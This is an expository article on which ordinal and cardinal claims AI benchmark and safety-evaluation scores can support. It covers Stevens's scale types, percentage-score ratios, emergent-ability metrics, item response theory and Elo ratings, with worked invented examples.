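# Ordinal and Cardinal Claims in AI Capability and Safety Evaluations

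## What kinds of claim a score can support

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves, run by a developer, a government institute or an outside researcher. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that different people can give the same test to different systems. A capability evaluation measures how well a system does some kind of work, such as programming or mathematics. A safety evaluation measures how often, or how easily, a system does something harmful or forbidden. Most evaluations produce a numerical score, which people mainly use to compare one system, or "model", with another. Some comparisons are between models in the same family (models from one developer or lineage that share training data and methods), and others are between models in different families.

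An ordinal claim is about order only: model A scored higher than model B, or A is safer than B. A cardinal claim is about size, either a difference ("as big a step as the last one") or a ratio ("three times as capable"). Cardinal claims need assumptions that ordinal claims do not. This is easy to overlook, because one table appears to support both. Take an invented benchmark of 100 questions and three invented models:

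| Model | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| A | 60 |
| B | 20 |
| C | 5 |

Scores on a 100-question test might be used to support three claims about models A, B and C: that A is better than B, that A's lead over B is bigger than B's lead over C, and that A is three times as good as B. If "good" means the number of these questions answered correctly, the scores are enough to establish all three. Usually "good" means something else, such as skill at mathematics or usefulness to a programmer, and then the claims need very different amounts of support.

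### Scales and their permitted transformations

The standard vocabulary comes from a dispute about hearing. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated for seven years whether human sensation can be measured, and its 19 members ended about as divided as they began. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist Stevens traced the disagreement to the meaning of the word "measurement". He proposed calling any assignment of numbers by a consistent rule measurement, and then classifying scales by which formulas can be applied to every number without making the scale unfit for its purpose. The more information the numbers carry, the fewer such formulas there are.

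Stevens distinguished four types. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, matched each of them to something that AI researchers record.

| Scale | Permitted transformations | Familiar example | Perrier's AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any relabelling that keeps different things different | Numbers on football shirts | Type of architecture |
| Ordinal | Any monotone transformation: order stays, gaps may stretch or shrink | Hardness of minerals | Place on a leaderboard |
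| Interval | Multiply by a positive constant and add any constant | Degrees Celsius | A hypothetical ability score estimated by item response theory |
| Ratio | Multiply by a positive constant | Length | Training time, energy use |

An interval scale has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero, so "twice as much" is meaningful. Under Stevens's quick test, a scale is not a ratio scale if adding a constant to every value does not misrepresent what was measured. It is not even an interval scale if squaring or cubing the values does not misrepresent it either.

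*Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) gives a test for individual claims. A numerical claim is meaningful if its truth or falsity stays the same under every permitted transformation of its numbers, so a false claim can still be meaningful. In its weather example, today's maximum is 110 degrees Fahrenheit and yesterday's was 100, a ratio of 1.10. In Celsius the maxima are 43.3 and 37.8, a ratio of 1.15. The claim that today is "1.10 times as hot" is therefore true in Fahrenheit and false in Celsius, and nothing about the weather favours either scale. Ratios of temperature differences are the same on both scales. If the maxima on three successive days are 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit, the first rise is 0.95 times the second, and this is also true in Celsius.

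The same treatment works on the three invented models:

| Transformation of score x | A | B | C | A–B gap | B–C gap | A ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 20 | 5 | 40 | 15 | 3 |
| x ÷ 100 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 3 |
| 2x + 20 | 140 | 60 | 30 | 80 | 30 | 2.33 |
| x² | 3,600 | 400 | 25 | 3,200 | 375 | 9 |
| log₁₀ x | 1.78 | 1.30 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 1.37 |

"A beats B" holds in every row. Adding a constant makes "A scores three times as high as B" false, and squaring turns three times into nine. The claim that A's lead over B is larger than B's lead over C survives squaring, because squaring stretches the top of the scale, where the larger gap already lies. Logarithms compress the top and make B's lead over C the larger one. So if the scores are only ordinal, the comparison of gaps is not meaningful. If they form an interval scale, the transformations in the last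 two rows are not allowed, and one may say both that the A–B gap is larger and that it is 2.67 times as large as the B–C gap (40 ÷ 15, or 80 ÷ 30).

### Averages of ordinal scores

Averages also rely on cardinal assumptions, but less visibly. *On Measurement Scales* (Larroulet Philippi, 2021) gives an example from Mohs's scale, which ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which can scratch which. One group of minerals has hardness 2, 3 and 4, and another has 3, 3 and 3, so both average 3. Replacing each value x with 2 to the power x preserves their order, but the first group (now 4, 8 and 16) then averages 9.3, while the second (now 8, 8 and 8) averages 8.

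The group with the higher average score will still have the higher average after any monotone transformation of the scale if its scores have first-order stochastic dominance over the other group's. This means that at every level of the scale, the share of its members at or below that level is no larger than the other group's, and at some level it is smaller. Many real comparisons do not meet this condition.

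When a person or a language model grades answers on a scale of, say, 1 to 10, averaging the grades treats the steps between them as equal. According to *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026), leaderboards routinely handle such grades as interval data, which causes systematic reversals in the estimated effects that more data cannot fix. The paper recommends a statistical model that allows unequal steps between grades.

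*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of language models that grade work in place of human workers, shows with one line of algebra that multiplying a judge's scores within a task by a positive constant and adding another constant preserves every ranking within the task but can produce any average. Suppose one judge gives three answers 2, 4 and 6 on a nine-point scale, and a second gives them 6, 7 and 8. The judges agree about every pair of answers, but the task's average is 4 under the first and 7 under the second. If the pass mark is 5, the average fails under the first judge and passes under the second. A judge can therefore agree perfectly with human workers about which answer is better and still be useless for deciding whether the answers are good enough.

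Statisticians have long disagreed about how strict to be about this. Stevens thought that "in the strictest propriety" one should not take means of ordinal data, but he saw no point in outlawing the practice, since it often leads to fruitful results. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to any use of the four types as a guide to which statistics to run, and complain that people who use them this way ignore both the early criticisms and decades of later work in data analysis. Their objection is a good argument against a blanket ban, but it gives less support to reading the size of a difference off the averages, because a method can reliably find the direction of a difference while its size still depends on how the grader spaced the grades.

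### Gaps with an order but no size

Some scales fall between the ordinal and the interval. Suppes and Zinnes describe one on which the gaps between values have an order but no fixed size. They call it hyperordinal and note its similarity to what the psychologist Clyde Coombs had called an ordered metric scale. Their example changes the values 1, 2, 4 and 8 to 1, 2, 5 and 15, so the successive gaps go from 1, 2 and 4 to 1, 3 and 10. The largest gap is still the largest, but it is now ten times the smallest instead of four times. Siegel (1956), in *A method for obtaining an ordered metric scale*, devised a practical way to collect data on people's preferences that ranks both the options and the distances between them.

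Larroulet Philippi considers a researcher who knows that the gaps on a scale are unequal but that none is three or more times as large as another. This is not an interval scale, but calling it ordinal discards information, since the researcher can rule out every transformation that stretches one gap to three times another. *On Measurement Scales* therefore describes interval and ordinal scales as the ends of a continuum of what researchers believe about gaps. At one end, they are certain that all gaps are equal. At the other, for averages to give no evidence, they must be certain that the gaps are wildly unequal, which is a strange thing to know about a scale that supposedly carries no information about gaps. On this view, most working scales fall in between, including Mohs's. Mohs believed that the steps of his scale, apart from the last, were even enough to allow quantitative analysis,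 and a physical study in 1954 largely supported this.

Suppose an evaluator of the invented models has grounds to think that no point on the benchmark is worth more than twice as much ability as any other. Counting the least valuable point as one unit, A's lead over B is worth at least 40 units and B's lead over C at most 30, so A's lead is larger. If a point can be worth up to three times another, the figures are 40 and 45, and either lead could be larger. The comparison is settled only if the limit is below 2.67, the ratio of the two leads in points. An evaluator can therefore tell which lead is larger without an interval scale, but needs some bound on how uneven the scale is.

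Rizza (2025) disputes the theoretical framing, arguing that Larroulet Philippi and several other recent writers cut measurement theory off from the scientific work that motivates it. The arithmetic of the bound holds whoever is right. Finding evidence for a bound is the hard part, and for a benchmark that evidence must come from something other than the scores.

### The score and the ability behind it

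One objection to squaring the scores of A, B and C is that they are counts, and squaring is not a permissible transformation of a count. Stevens classed counting as a ratio scale. Suppes and Zinnes call it an absolute scale, which permits no transformation at all, because the number of people in a room does not depend on a choice of unit. So "A answered three times as many questions as B" is a valid ratio claim, though comparing their numbers of errors or their odds of success would give a different ratio.

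A percentage score supports a claim about questions, but the reader of an evaluation normally wants to know about ability. More ability should bring a higher score, but nothing fixes how much higher, so the percentage indicates ability only up to some monotone transformation. Stevens evidently saw the difference, since a later version of his classification, published in 1959 and reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists counts under ratio scales and raw scores under ordinal ones.

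In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that AI capability has no good y-axis and gives two reasons to distrust inferring ability from percentage scores. First, the ends of the scale are artificial. A model that scores zero on a benchmark is seldom wholly incapable, and one that scores 100% has seldom mastered the subject. Second, the value of a percentage point can vary enormously along the scale. For an autopilot, perhaps only the last fraction of a percent matters, and anything less is equally useless. For making scientific breakthroughs, perhaps any success rate above zero is transformative, and further gains matter much less.

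Lewis's main argument divides the inference into two steps. The first, from the measurement to the trait that the test measures (say, from marks on a maths test to skill at questions of that kind), depends on the test's reliability. The second, from that trait to what people care about (say, being good at mathematics), depends on the test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the property it is said to measure. For an ordinal claim, both links can be loose. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but hardly anyone would make the cardinal claim that the first person is 50% better. Lewis argues that for a cardinal claim, the link between the measurement and the trait must be close to a law of nature, and the trait must be almost identical to what people care about.

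Both steps hold for sprinting. A stopwatch measures time on a ratio scale, and being fast over 100 metres means little more than covering the distance in less time. Someone who takes 20 seconds is therefore about half as fast as a professional.

Measurements of footballers' skills can fail to show how much better one player is than another for two reasons. Running speed has a ratio scale, and faster players are better, other things equal, but footballing ability does not rise in proportion to speed. Ball control lacks even such a scale, because a skills test can rank players without any guarantee that its points are evenly spaced. It is also unclear which quantity to measure. Lewis notes that Zinedine Zidane did not run ten times faster than an ordinary professional or kick the ball ten times harder, while the best players are ahead of the rest by orders of magnitude in championships and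 lifetime earnings. Both comparisons put Zidane first, but they give very different sizes for the gap. The same problem would arise for a benchmark scored in minutes of human working time, because minutes are a ratio scale but may not be the right measure of capability.

### Where order fails too

Positive correlations are not enough to support an ordinal inference across two steps, although Lewis says that the inference survives as long as the correlations are above zero. Safer and Watson (2008), in *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies*, point out that if X correlates positively with Y, and Y with Z, X need not correlate positively with Z. In a baseball example retold by Good Morning America, triples correlated positively with base hits among New York Yankees batters, and base hits with home runs, but triples did not correlate positively with home runs.

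If a benchmark correlates strongly enough with a skill, and the skill with usefulness, then the benchmark must correlate positively with usefulness. If the first two correlations are r and s, both positive, the third can be as low as rs − √(1 − r²)√(1 − s²), which is above zero only when r² + s² exceeds 1. When both are 0.8, the third is at least 0.28, but when both are 0.6, it can be as low as −0.28. Claims about order therefore need much weaker correlations than claims about size, but a benchmark that tracks a skill weakly, where the skill itself tracks usefulness weakly, may not even put models in the right order of usefulness. Even a positive correlation only makes the order likely across many pairs of models, and is weak evidence about a single pair whose scores differ by a point or two.

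An ordinal claim can also fail because the systems have no single order. Perrier observes that one system may beat another on some tasks and lose to it on others, so the accurate result may be a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs unranked. Lewis makes the same point with countries. Iceland is more democratic than the United States, which is more democratic than North Korea, but Singapore and Serbia fall short of democracy in such different ways that it is hard to say which is more democratic.

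The countries also show that people can sometimes order gaps in a property for which they have no scale. The gap between the United States and North Korea is clearly larger than the one between Iceland and the United States. But intuition soon fails, and it is hard to say whether the gap between China and Turkey is larger than the one between Turkey and Norway.

Lewis concedes that such judgements rule out the more absurd transformations, but sets the bar for useful intervals at "all-but-identification, not barely-better-than-nothing". Larroulet Philippi holds that even partial knowledge of the gaps supports some inferences. Much of this disagreement depends on which claim the score is meant to support. Lewis's bar is right for "A is three times as capable as B", or for a statement that progress has doubled in speed, because a moderate distortion of the scale changes the answer. It is too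 high for "A's lead over B is larger than B's lead over C", which in the invented table remains true under any distortion up to a factor of 2.67.

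## Percentage scores and the different ratios they give

Suppose one model improves from 90% to 95% on a benchmark while another improves from 50% to 60%. Which improvement is larger depends on how one compares the scores:

| Figure | 90% to 95% | 50% to 60% | Practical question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in points | 5 | 10 | How many more tasks in every 100 succeed? |
| Success ratio (new successes ÷ old) | 1.06 | 1.2 | By what factor does the output of the same number of attempts grow? |
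| Error ratio (old errors ÷ new) | 2 | 1.25 | By what factor does the number of failures shrink? |
| Odds ratio (new odds ÷ old) | 2.1 | 1.5 | By what factor does the number of successes per failure grow? |

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they go from 9 to 19 in the first case and from 1 to 1.5 in the second. The odds ratio is always the success ratio multiplied by the error ratio.

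Both models improved by all four measures. The second improvement is larger by the difference and the success ratio, but the first is larger by the error ratio and the odds ratio. A developer could truthfully report the first as "6% more correct answers" or as "half as many errors".

Even for one user, which improvement is larger can depend on whether savings are measured as a percentage or in dollars. If a firm runs 100 tasks and pays $20 to repair each failure, the first improvement halves its repair bill from $200 to $100. The second saves twice as much money by cutting the bill from $1,000 to $800.

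If a job has ten steps that must all succeed, and the percentages give the independent chance of success at each step, the first improvement raises the share of jobs completed from 35% to 60%. The second raises it from 0.1% to 0.6%, a sixfold increase that still leaves the model useless for most purposes.

### Floors, ceilings and faulty questions

The artificial ends of the scale, which Lewis warned about, distort these ratios. On a multiple-choice test, even random guessing scores above zero. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that their models stayed near 25% on MMLU, an exam with four options per question, until training had gone far enough.

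If a model guesses at random on four-option questions whenever it does not know the answer, the share of answers it knows is its score minus 25, divided by 75. Scores of 40% and 55% then correspond to knowing 20% and 40% of the answers, and the success ratio rises from 1.4 to 2. The error ratio stays at 1.33 because the correction multiplies both models' error rates by the same factor.

On a test where guessing doesn't help, models with different abilities can all score zero. A model that solves one problem in a thousand will get zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten, the same score as a model that can solve none.

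Faulty questions lower the maximum score a model can get by answering correctly. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level knowledge, could be incorrect. The benchmark's team partly replicated the finding, according to the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*.

Much smaller faults matter near the top of the scale. Suppose three questions in 100 have wrong answer keys and both models lose those points. If the models score 90% and 95%, they made seven and two real errors, a ratio of 3.5 instead of 2. With five faulty questions, they made five and none. Removing the faulty questions leaves the success ratio unchanged, but it could change the order of two models a point apart if one gained its lead by matching wrong keys.

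### The Y-axis problem

A benchmark designer's choice of questions also affects the ratios. The next table starts with two models that score 90% and 95% on 100 questions, then adds easy questions that both answer correctly or hard ones that both get wrong.

| Questions added | Scores | Difference | Success ratio | Error ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90%, 95% | 5 | 1.06 | 2 | 2.11 |
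| 100 easy | 95%, 97.5% | 2.5 | 1.03 | 2 | 2.05 |
| 100 hard | 45%, 47.5% | 2.5 | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| 50 easy, 50 hard | 70%, 72.5% | 2.5 | 1.04 | 1.09 | 1.13 |

Adding easy questions of this kind does not change the error ratio, and adding hard ones does not change the success ratio, but adding a mixture changes every figure. The order of the models stays the same unless the new questions favour the weaker model by enough to outweigh its deficit.

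Lizka Vaintrob (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, argues that this undermines much of what people do with plots of benchmark scores over time. Looking for speed-ups, interpreting slopes and extending trend lines all require scores proportional to the thing of interest, but most benchmarks are "grab-bags" of tasks scored by the fraction completed. Vaintrob describes such a benchmark as a warped projection of ability that stretches regions where the designer included many tasks of similar difficulty and compresses others. Nobody understands the warping well enough to undo it and recover the trend in ability.

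Her example is FrontierMath, whose main set consists of 300 problems that are generally hard for humans. A score of 50% does not mean that a model is halfway to automating mathematics. A sudden rise of 20 points means 60 more solved problems, which could come from a general advance in mathematical skill or from a single new technique that made 60 similar problems solvable. Someone has to look at the problems to tell which, and is then using the benchmark more as a collection of test cases than as a measurement scale.

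Vaintrob considers even the ranking of models by score unreliable, because some models solve fewer of the easier problems than their rivals but more of the harder ones. In December 2025, as she read the results, one of Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro solved about 40% of the problems in the main set and 20% in an extra-difficult "Tier 4", while the other solved 60% and 5%. On a test combining the two sets, the second model would score higher if Tier 4 problems made up less than about 57% of the total, and the first would score higher if they made up more. A model with a lower score might therefore be better at mathematics.

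The essay is informal, and Vaintrob says she does not know how warped existing benchmarks are. Her evidence is what she calls a weak observation, that different benchmarks do not seem to show jumps and plateaus at the same time. Her argument shows that the choice of tasks can produce the shape of a curve, but separate evidence is needed to tell whether it does in a given case.

### Stricter definitions of success

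Changing what counts as success can change the ratios between scores even when the questions stay the same. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants each.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The main metric is stricter because a model passes a family only if it gets all four variants right across repeated attempts. On this metric the same five models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Their failure rate was therefore 2% to 4% per answer but averaged 14% per family, which is 3.5 to 7 times as high.

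The criterion also changes how far apart the models appear. Twelve models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored between 98.5% and 100% under a lenient criterion that allowed four tries. Under a strict criterion, they scored between 18.6% and 92.4%, so the highest score was about five times the lowest.

Evaluators have to measure a model's consistency directly, because they can't calculate it from the single-try score when errors cluster on particular questions. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can still fail most multi-step tasks as small errors compound. If errors are independent, a model fails more than half of its tasks once they reach 17 steps at 96% accuracy per step, or 35 steps at 98%. But the errors in this benchmark were not independent, because the best models got every answer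 right more often than independent errors would allow. With even two attempts at each of four variants, a model with 97% accuracy and independent errors would get all eight answers right only 78% of the time, while the best models achieved 86%. Repeated attempts raise a similar problem in safety tests.

None of these percentages estimates how often models fail at everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that had caused at least one error when five models tried them four times each. The scores also depend on the mix of questions. Mistakes in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers, and Rojas reports that 316 of the 544 prompts include an image, so a version with fewer images would probably have produced higher scores.

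### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers disagreed earlier about whether AI abilities appear suddenly. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which are absent in smaller language models, present in larger ones, and impossible to predict by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In their plots, scores stayed near the minimum as models grew, then rose sharply.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that the jumps came from the metric. Language models write in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or digits. If an answer has five tokens and a model gets each right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p to the power of 5. Steady progress on single tokens then looks like a takeoff:

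| Chance that a token is right | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 60% | 8% | 2.0 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

Every column puts the models in the same order. The middle one accelerates, while the other two move in equal steps.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's GPT-3 family with two kinds of arithmetic problem. When they scored the same outputs by the approximate number of wrong tokens, the jumps became smooth curves. When they kept the original metric but added more test questions, the small models scored above chance, so their apparent zeros had been a floor effect. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under one of two all-or-nothing metrics, which require either an exact match with the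 right answer or the highest probability on the right option.

Later work found jumps that a change of metric does not remove. Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models and plotted their scores against training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On MMLU and a Chinese counterpart, accuracy stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed. The probability the models gave to the correct option, a continuous measure, began to rise at the same point. The Brier score, another continuous measure, is the squared error of the predicted probabilities. It improved earlier, but until the loss reached that threshold it was no better than 0.75, the score for giving all four options equal probability.

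Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined checkpoints from 50 training runs, ten at each of five model sizes. In one task the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability of the correct next token stayed very small, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. The jump came at different times in different runs, earlier on average in larger models, and never came in some of the small models. Although a harsh metric can create jumps in a curve, averaging can also hide them, because an average over many such runs would rise gradually.

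Two reviews, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps in ability but not others. A jump in a percentage score is therefore weak evidence of a jump in ability until a finer measure also shows it. But the finer measure is not automatically the right one. An answer with four of five digits right is useless to someone who needs the correct sum, so the exact-match curve tracks usefulness for that person.

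### Whether ordinal scores may be averaged

Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search engines, have argued about whether a metric needs equal steps. One standard metric, reciprocal rank (RR), scores a page of search results 1 if the first relevant result is in first place, 1/2 if it is in second, 1/3 if it is in third, and so on. Evaluators average these scores over many queries. In 2017 Norbert Fuhr began a list of common mistakes with "Thou shalt not compute RR". He argued that the scale is only ordinal because the drop from first place to second equals the drop from second place to no relevant result. Ferrante and colleagues later proposed replacing the values of such metrics with evenly spaced ones.

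Moffat (2022), in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, replies that one may turn ordered categories into numbers and average them if there is an outside reason for each number. His example is a university that pays its four ranks of professor $700, $750, $850 and $1,000 a week. With one, four, three and two professors at those ranks, the weekly bill is $8,250 and the average salary is $825. The ranks are ordinal and the pay steps are uneven, but the average is still meaningful, even though no rank earns that amount.

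Reciprocal rank could have the same kind of support. Moffat imagines a search company that finds users value a page of results at one cent if the first relevant result is at the top, half a cent if it is second and a third of a cent if it is third. The average reciprocal rank would then be the average value of a page in cents, and respacing the scores evenly would make them less accurate.

The justification holds only for the quantity the numbers came from. Moffat notes that a $50 pay rise may satisfy a junior professor as much as a $100 rise satisfies someone a rank higher, so a study of satisfaction would need different numbers. He also wants people to choose the numbers before they see the results.

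This is a better rule than a ban on averaging, but it is demanding because the search company's research is hypothetical and somebody would have to do the real equivalent. A percentage score gives every question the same value, which suits a firm whose benchmark is a sample of its own jobs, each worth about the same to it. FrontierMath provides no such values for its questions, so Vaintrob places more trust in measures already expressed in real-world quantities, such as the profits an AI agent earns.

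## Estimating ability from right and wrong answers

Item response theory (IRT) uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate each test taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. Psychologists developed it for human exams, and evaluators now apply it to AI models, often so they can use fewer questions. Ability is "latent", meaning that nobody observes it directly. IRT software reports it as a number on an evenly marked scale, which appears to support claims about how much two models differ in ability that the percentage of correct answers cannot support.

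### The Rasch model

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest IRT model in 1960. It gives each test taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty b on the same scale, and assumes that

log-odds of success = θ − b.

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and their unit is the logit. When ability equals difficulty, the log-odds are 0, the odds are 1 and the chance of success is 50%. Solving for the chance of success p gives an S-shaped curve, the logistic function:

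p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − θ)).

A curve that turns the gap between ability and difficulty into a chance of success is a link function.

Now compare models A and B on one question. Their log-odds differ by (θ_A − b) − (θ_B − b), which is θ_A − θ_B. The difficulty cancels. A difference between logarithms is a ratio between the original numbers, so A's odds are e^(θ_A − θ_B) times B's, and this factor is the same on every question. A gap of 1.10 logits triples the odds:

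| B's chance | B's odds | A's odds | A's chance | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 3 | 75% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 | 27 | 96.4% | 6.4 |
| 1% | 0.0101 | 0.0303 | 2.9% | 1.9 |

Tripling the odds of success can therefore mean very different improvements. It nearly triples the successes of a user whose tasks succeed 1% of the time, while a user whose tasks succeed 90% of the time gets few extra successes but has failures cut by a factor of 2.8. The Rasch model assumes that the odds ratio between two success rates stays constant, rather than their difference, success ratio or error ratio.

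The odds ratio of three between A and B holds for each question but not for total scores. Suppose B has a 90% chance of correctly answering each question in one half of a benchmark and a 1% chance in the other half. B then scores 45.5% on average and A scores 49.7%, which gives an odds ratio of only 1.18. To recover the factor of three, an evaluator has to work from the answers to individual questions.

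If the model holds, two evaluators with different sets of questions will find the same gap between A and B, apart from sampling error. Rasch called this "specific objectivity". *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* (Perline, Wright and Wainer, 1979) describes it as being able to compare two people independently of the questions, and two questions independently of the people. Percentage scores do not have this property, since adding easy or hard questions changes them.

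Software estimates abilities and difficulties by searching for the values that make the observed answers most probable. Under the Rasch model, the number of right answers contains all the information in the data about a test taker's ability. AI models that took the same questions and got the same number right therefore receive the same estimate. Ranking them by estimated ability gives the same order as ranking them by score, so the Rasch model adds only the spacing between them. It gives no finite estimate to an AI model that got everything right or everything wrong. Its scale also has no true zero, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions.

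### Elo ratings and "twice the strength"

Chess ratings use the same mathematics with an opponent in place of a question. The Bradley–Terry model gives each player a positive strength s and assumes that

chance that A beats B = s_A ÷ (s_A + s_B).

The odds that A wins are then s_A ÷ s_B, and the log-odds are the difference between the logarithms of the strengths. This is the Rasch model with s = e^θ. Elo ratings, used in chess, are these logarithms in other units. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and doubling the odds takes about 120 points. An evaluator can treat each benchmark question as an opponent that a model beats by answering correctly. On leaderboards where users choose between two chatbots' answers, the opponents are the two chatbots.

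Strength has a true zero, the strength of a player who always loses, so ratios of strength are meaningful. A player with twice the strength of another has twice the odds of winning against any opponent. Against an opponent of strength 4, a player of strength 1 wins 20% of games and a player of strength 2 wins 33%. Ratios of Elo ratings aren't meaningful in this way, because adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would change the ratios but not the predictions.

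The claim covers winning this game against the rated opponents, and even a change in format can alter it. If A has twice B's strength, A wins two games in three, which is odds of 2. In a best-of-three match, A wins 74% of the time, and the odds rise to 2.86. The players are the same, but a longer match leaves less room for luck. Lewis similarly points out that the stronger tennis player wins more reliably than the stronger football team.

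The limitation matters little in chess, where being good and winning are nearly the same thing. It matters more for most work, which is not a contest. If one model beats another in 99.9% of programming contests, its odds of winning are about 1,000 to 1, but hardly anyone would conclude that it is a thousand times better at programming.

### Questions that discriminate differently

The Rasch model assumes that every question separates strong from weak test takers equally sharply. Real questions usually differ in this, so many IRT models add a discrimination parameter a, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability:

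log-odds of success = a(θ − b).

This is the two-parameter model. The log-odds of A and B now differ by a(θ_A − θ_B), so the factor between their odds depends on the question. For the same gap of 1.10:

| Discrimination of the question | A's odds ÷ B's odds |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 |

A now has three times B's odds on only some questions. But if A's lead over B in ability is twice B's lead over C, then the difference in log-odds between A and B is twice that between B and C on every question, whatever its discrimination. This cardinal claim still depends on the logistic curve.

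Unequal discriminations can also make one question harder than another for weaker models but easier for stronger ones. Suppose two questions both have difficulty 0, but the first has discrimination 0.5 and the second has discrimination 2. A model with ability −1 has a 38% chance of answering the first correctly and a 12% chance of answering the second correctly. For a model with ability 1, the chances are 62% and 88%.

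The two-parameter model can even rank test takers in a different order than accuracy does, because it weights each right answer by the question's discrimination. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, point out that two AI models with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates if they fail on different questions. On a test of three questions with discriminations 0.5, 0.5 and 2, an AI model that solves only the last question gets a higher ability estimate than one that solves only the other two.

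The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, uses a two-parameter model of this kind. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) argues that IRT parameters are hard to interpret and depend strongly on which AI systems and benchmarks the evaluator includes. Specific objectivity was supposed to prevent this dependence.

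### The case for an interval scale

Two lumps of clay pressed together weigh as much as the two lumps apart. Nobody can join two test takers into one with the sum of their abilities, and psychologists once inferred that they could have only ordinal scales. In 1964 R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed that measurement does not need this kind of joining. In their theory, additive conjoint measurement, two factors together determine the order of some outcome, and if that order has the right pattern, both factors have interval scales. Perline and colleagues apply this to tests, where the factors are ability and the easiness of a question, and the outcome is the chance of success. The argument has four premises:

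1. The chance of success depends only on the test taker's ability and the question's easiness.
2. The test takers come in the same order on every question, and the questions come in the same order for every test taker.
3. Gaps in ability and gaps in easiness trade off consistently against each other.
4. The abilities and questions are varied enough that a gap in one can match any gap in the other, and no gap is infinitely larger than another.

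Some monotone transformation therefore turns each chance of success into the sum of ability and easiness. Only the unit and the zero remain to be chosen, so ability and easiness are measured on interval scales. The Rasch model is the case where the transformation is the log-odds.

The premise about trade-offs does most of the work, and its best-known form is called double cancellation. These invented chances of success violate it:

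| Model | Easy question | Medium question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 95% | 80% | 70% |
| Middle | 85% | 60% | 40% |
| Weak | 65% | 45% | 10% |

The models rank in the same order on every question, and every model finds the questions harder from left to right. But if the chance of a right answer rises with ability plus easiness, no spacing of the models and questions can produce this table. Weak does better on the medium question (45%) than Middle does on the hard one (40%), so the ability gap between Weak and Middle is smaller than the easiness gap between medium and hard. Middle does better on the easy question (85%) than Strong does on the medium one (80%), so the gap between Middle and Strong is smaller than the gap between easy and medium. Together, these imply that the gap between Weak and Strong is smaller than the gap between easy and hard. Weak should therefore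 do better on the easy question than Strong does on the hard one, but Weak gets 65% and Strong gets 70%.

Passing such tests is necessary for an interval scale but does not guarantee one, and no finite set of answers can test the fourth premise directly. Perline and colleagues tried the approach on records of 490 people released from American prisons. They treated nine yes-or-no facts, such as whether someone had recently held a job for six months, as test questions, and the ability to complete parole as the latent trait. A program that searched for the best monotone transformation, without assuming the logistic curve, gave abilities that correlated at 0.997 with the Rasch estimates. The overall fit was, if anything, too good, but the difficulties of six of the nine questions were unstable across people with different total scores. The assumption that makes comparisons independent of the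 questions had therefore failed, and the overall fit did not reveal it.

An evaluator can estimate an AI model's chance of success on a question by asking it repeatedly, starting a fresh conversation each time. Perline and colleagues note that this would not work with a person, because the answers would not be independent.

### Other scales that predict the same answers

The psychometrician Frederic Lord drew attention to how much freedom remains in choosing the ability scale. Replacing every ability in any fitted IRT model with an increasing function of itself, and reshaping the link function to match, leaves each test taker's predicted chance of success on every question unchanged. No set of answers can therefore favour one version over the other.

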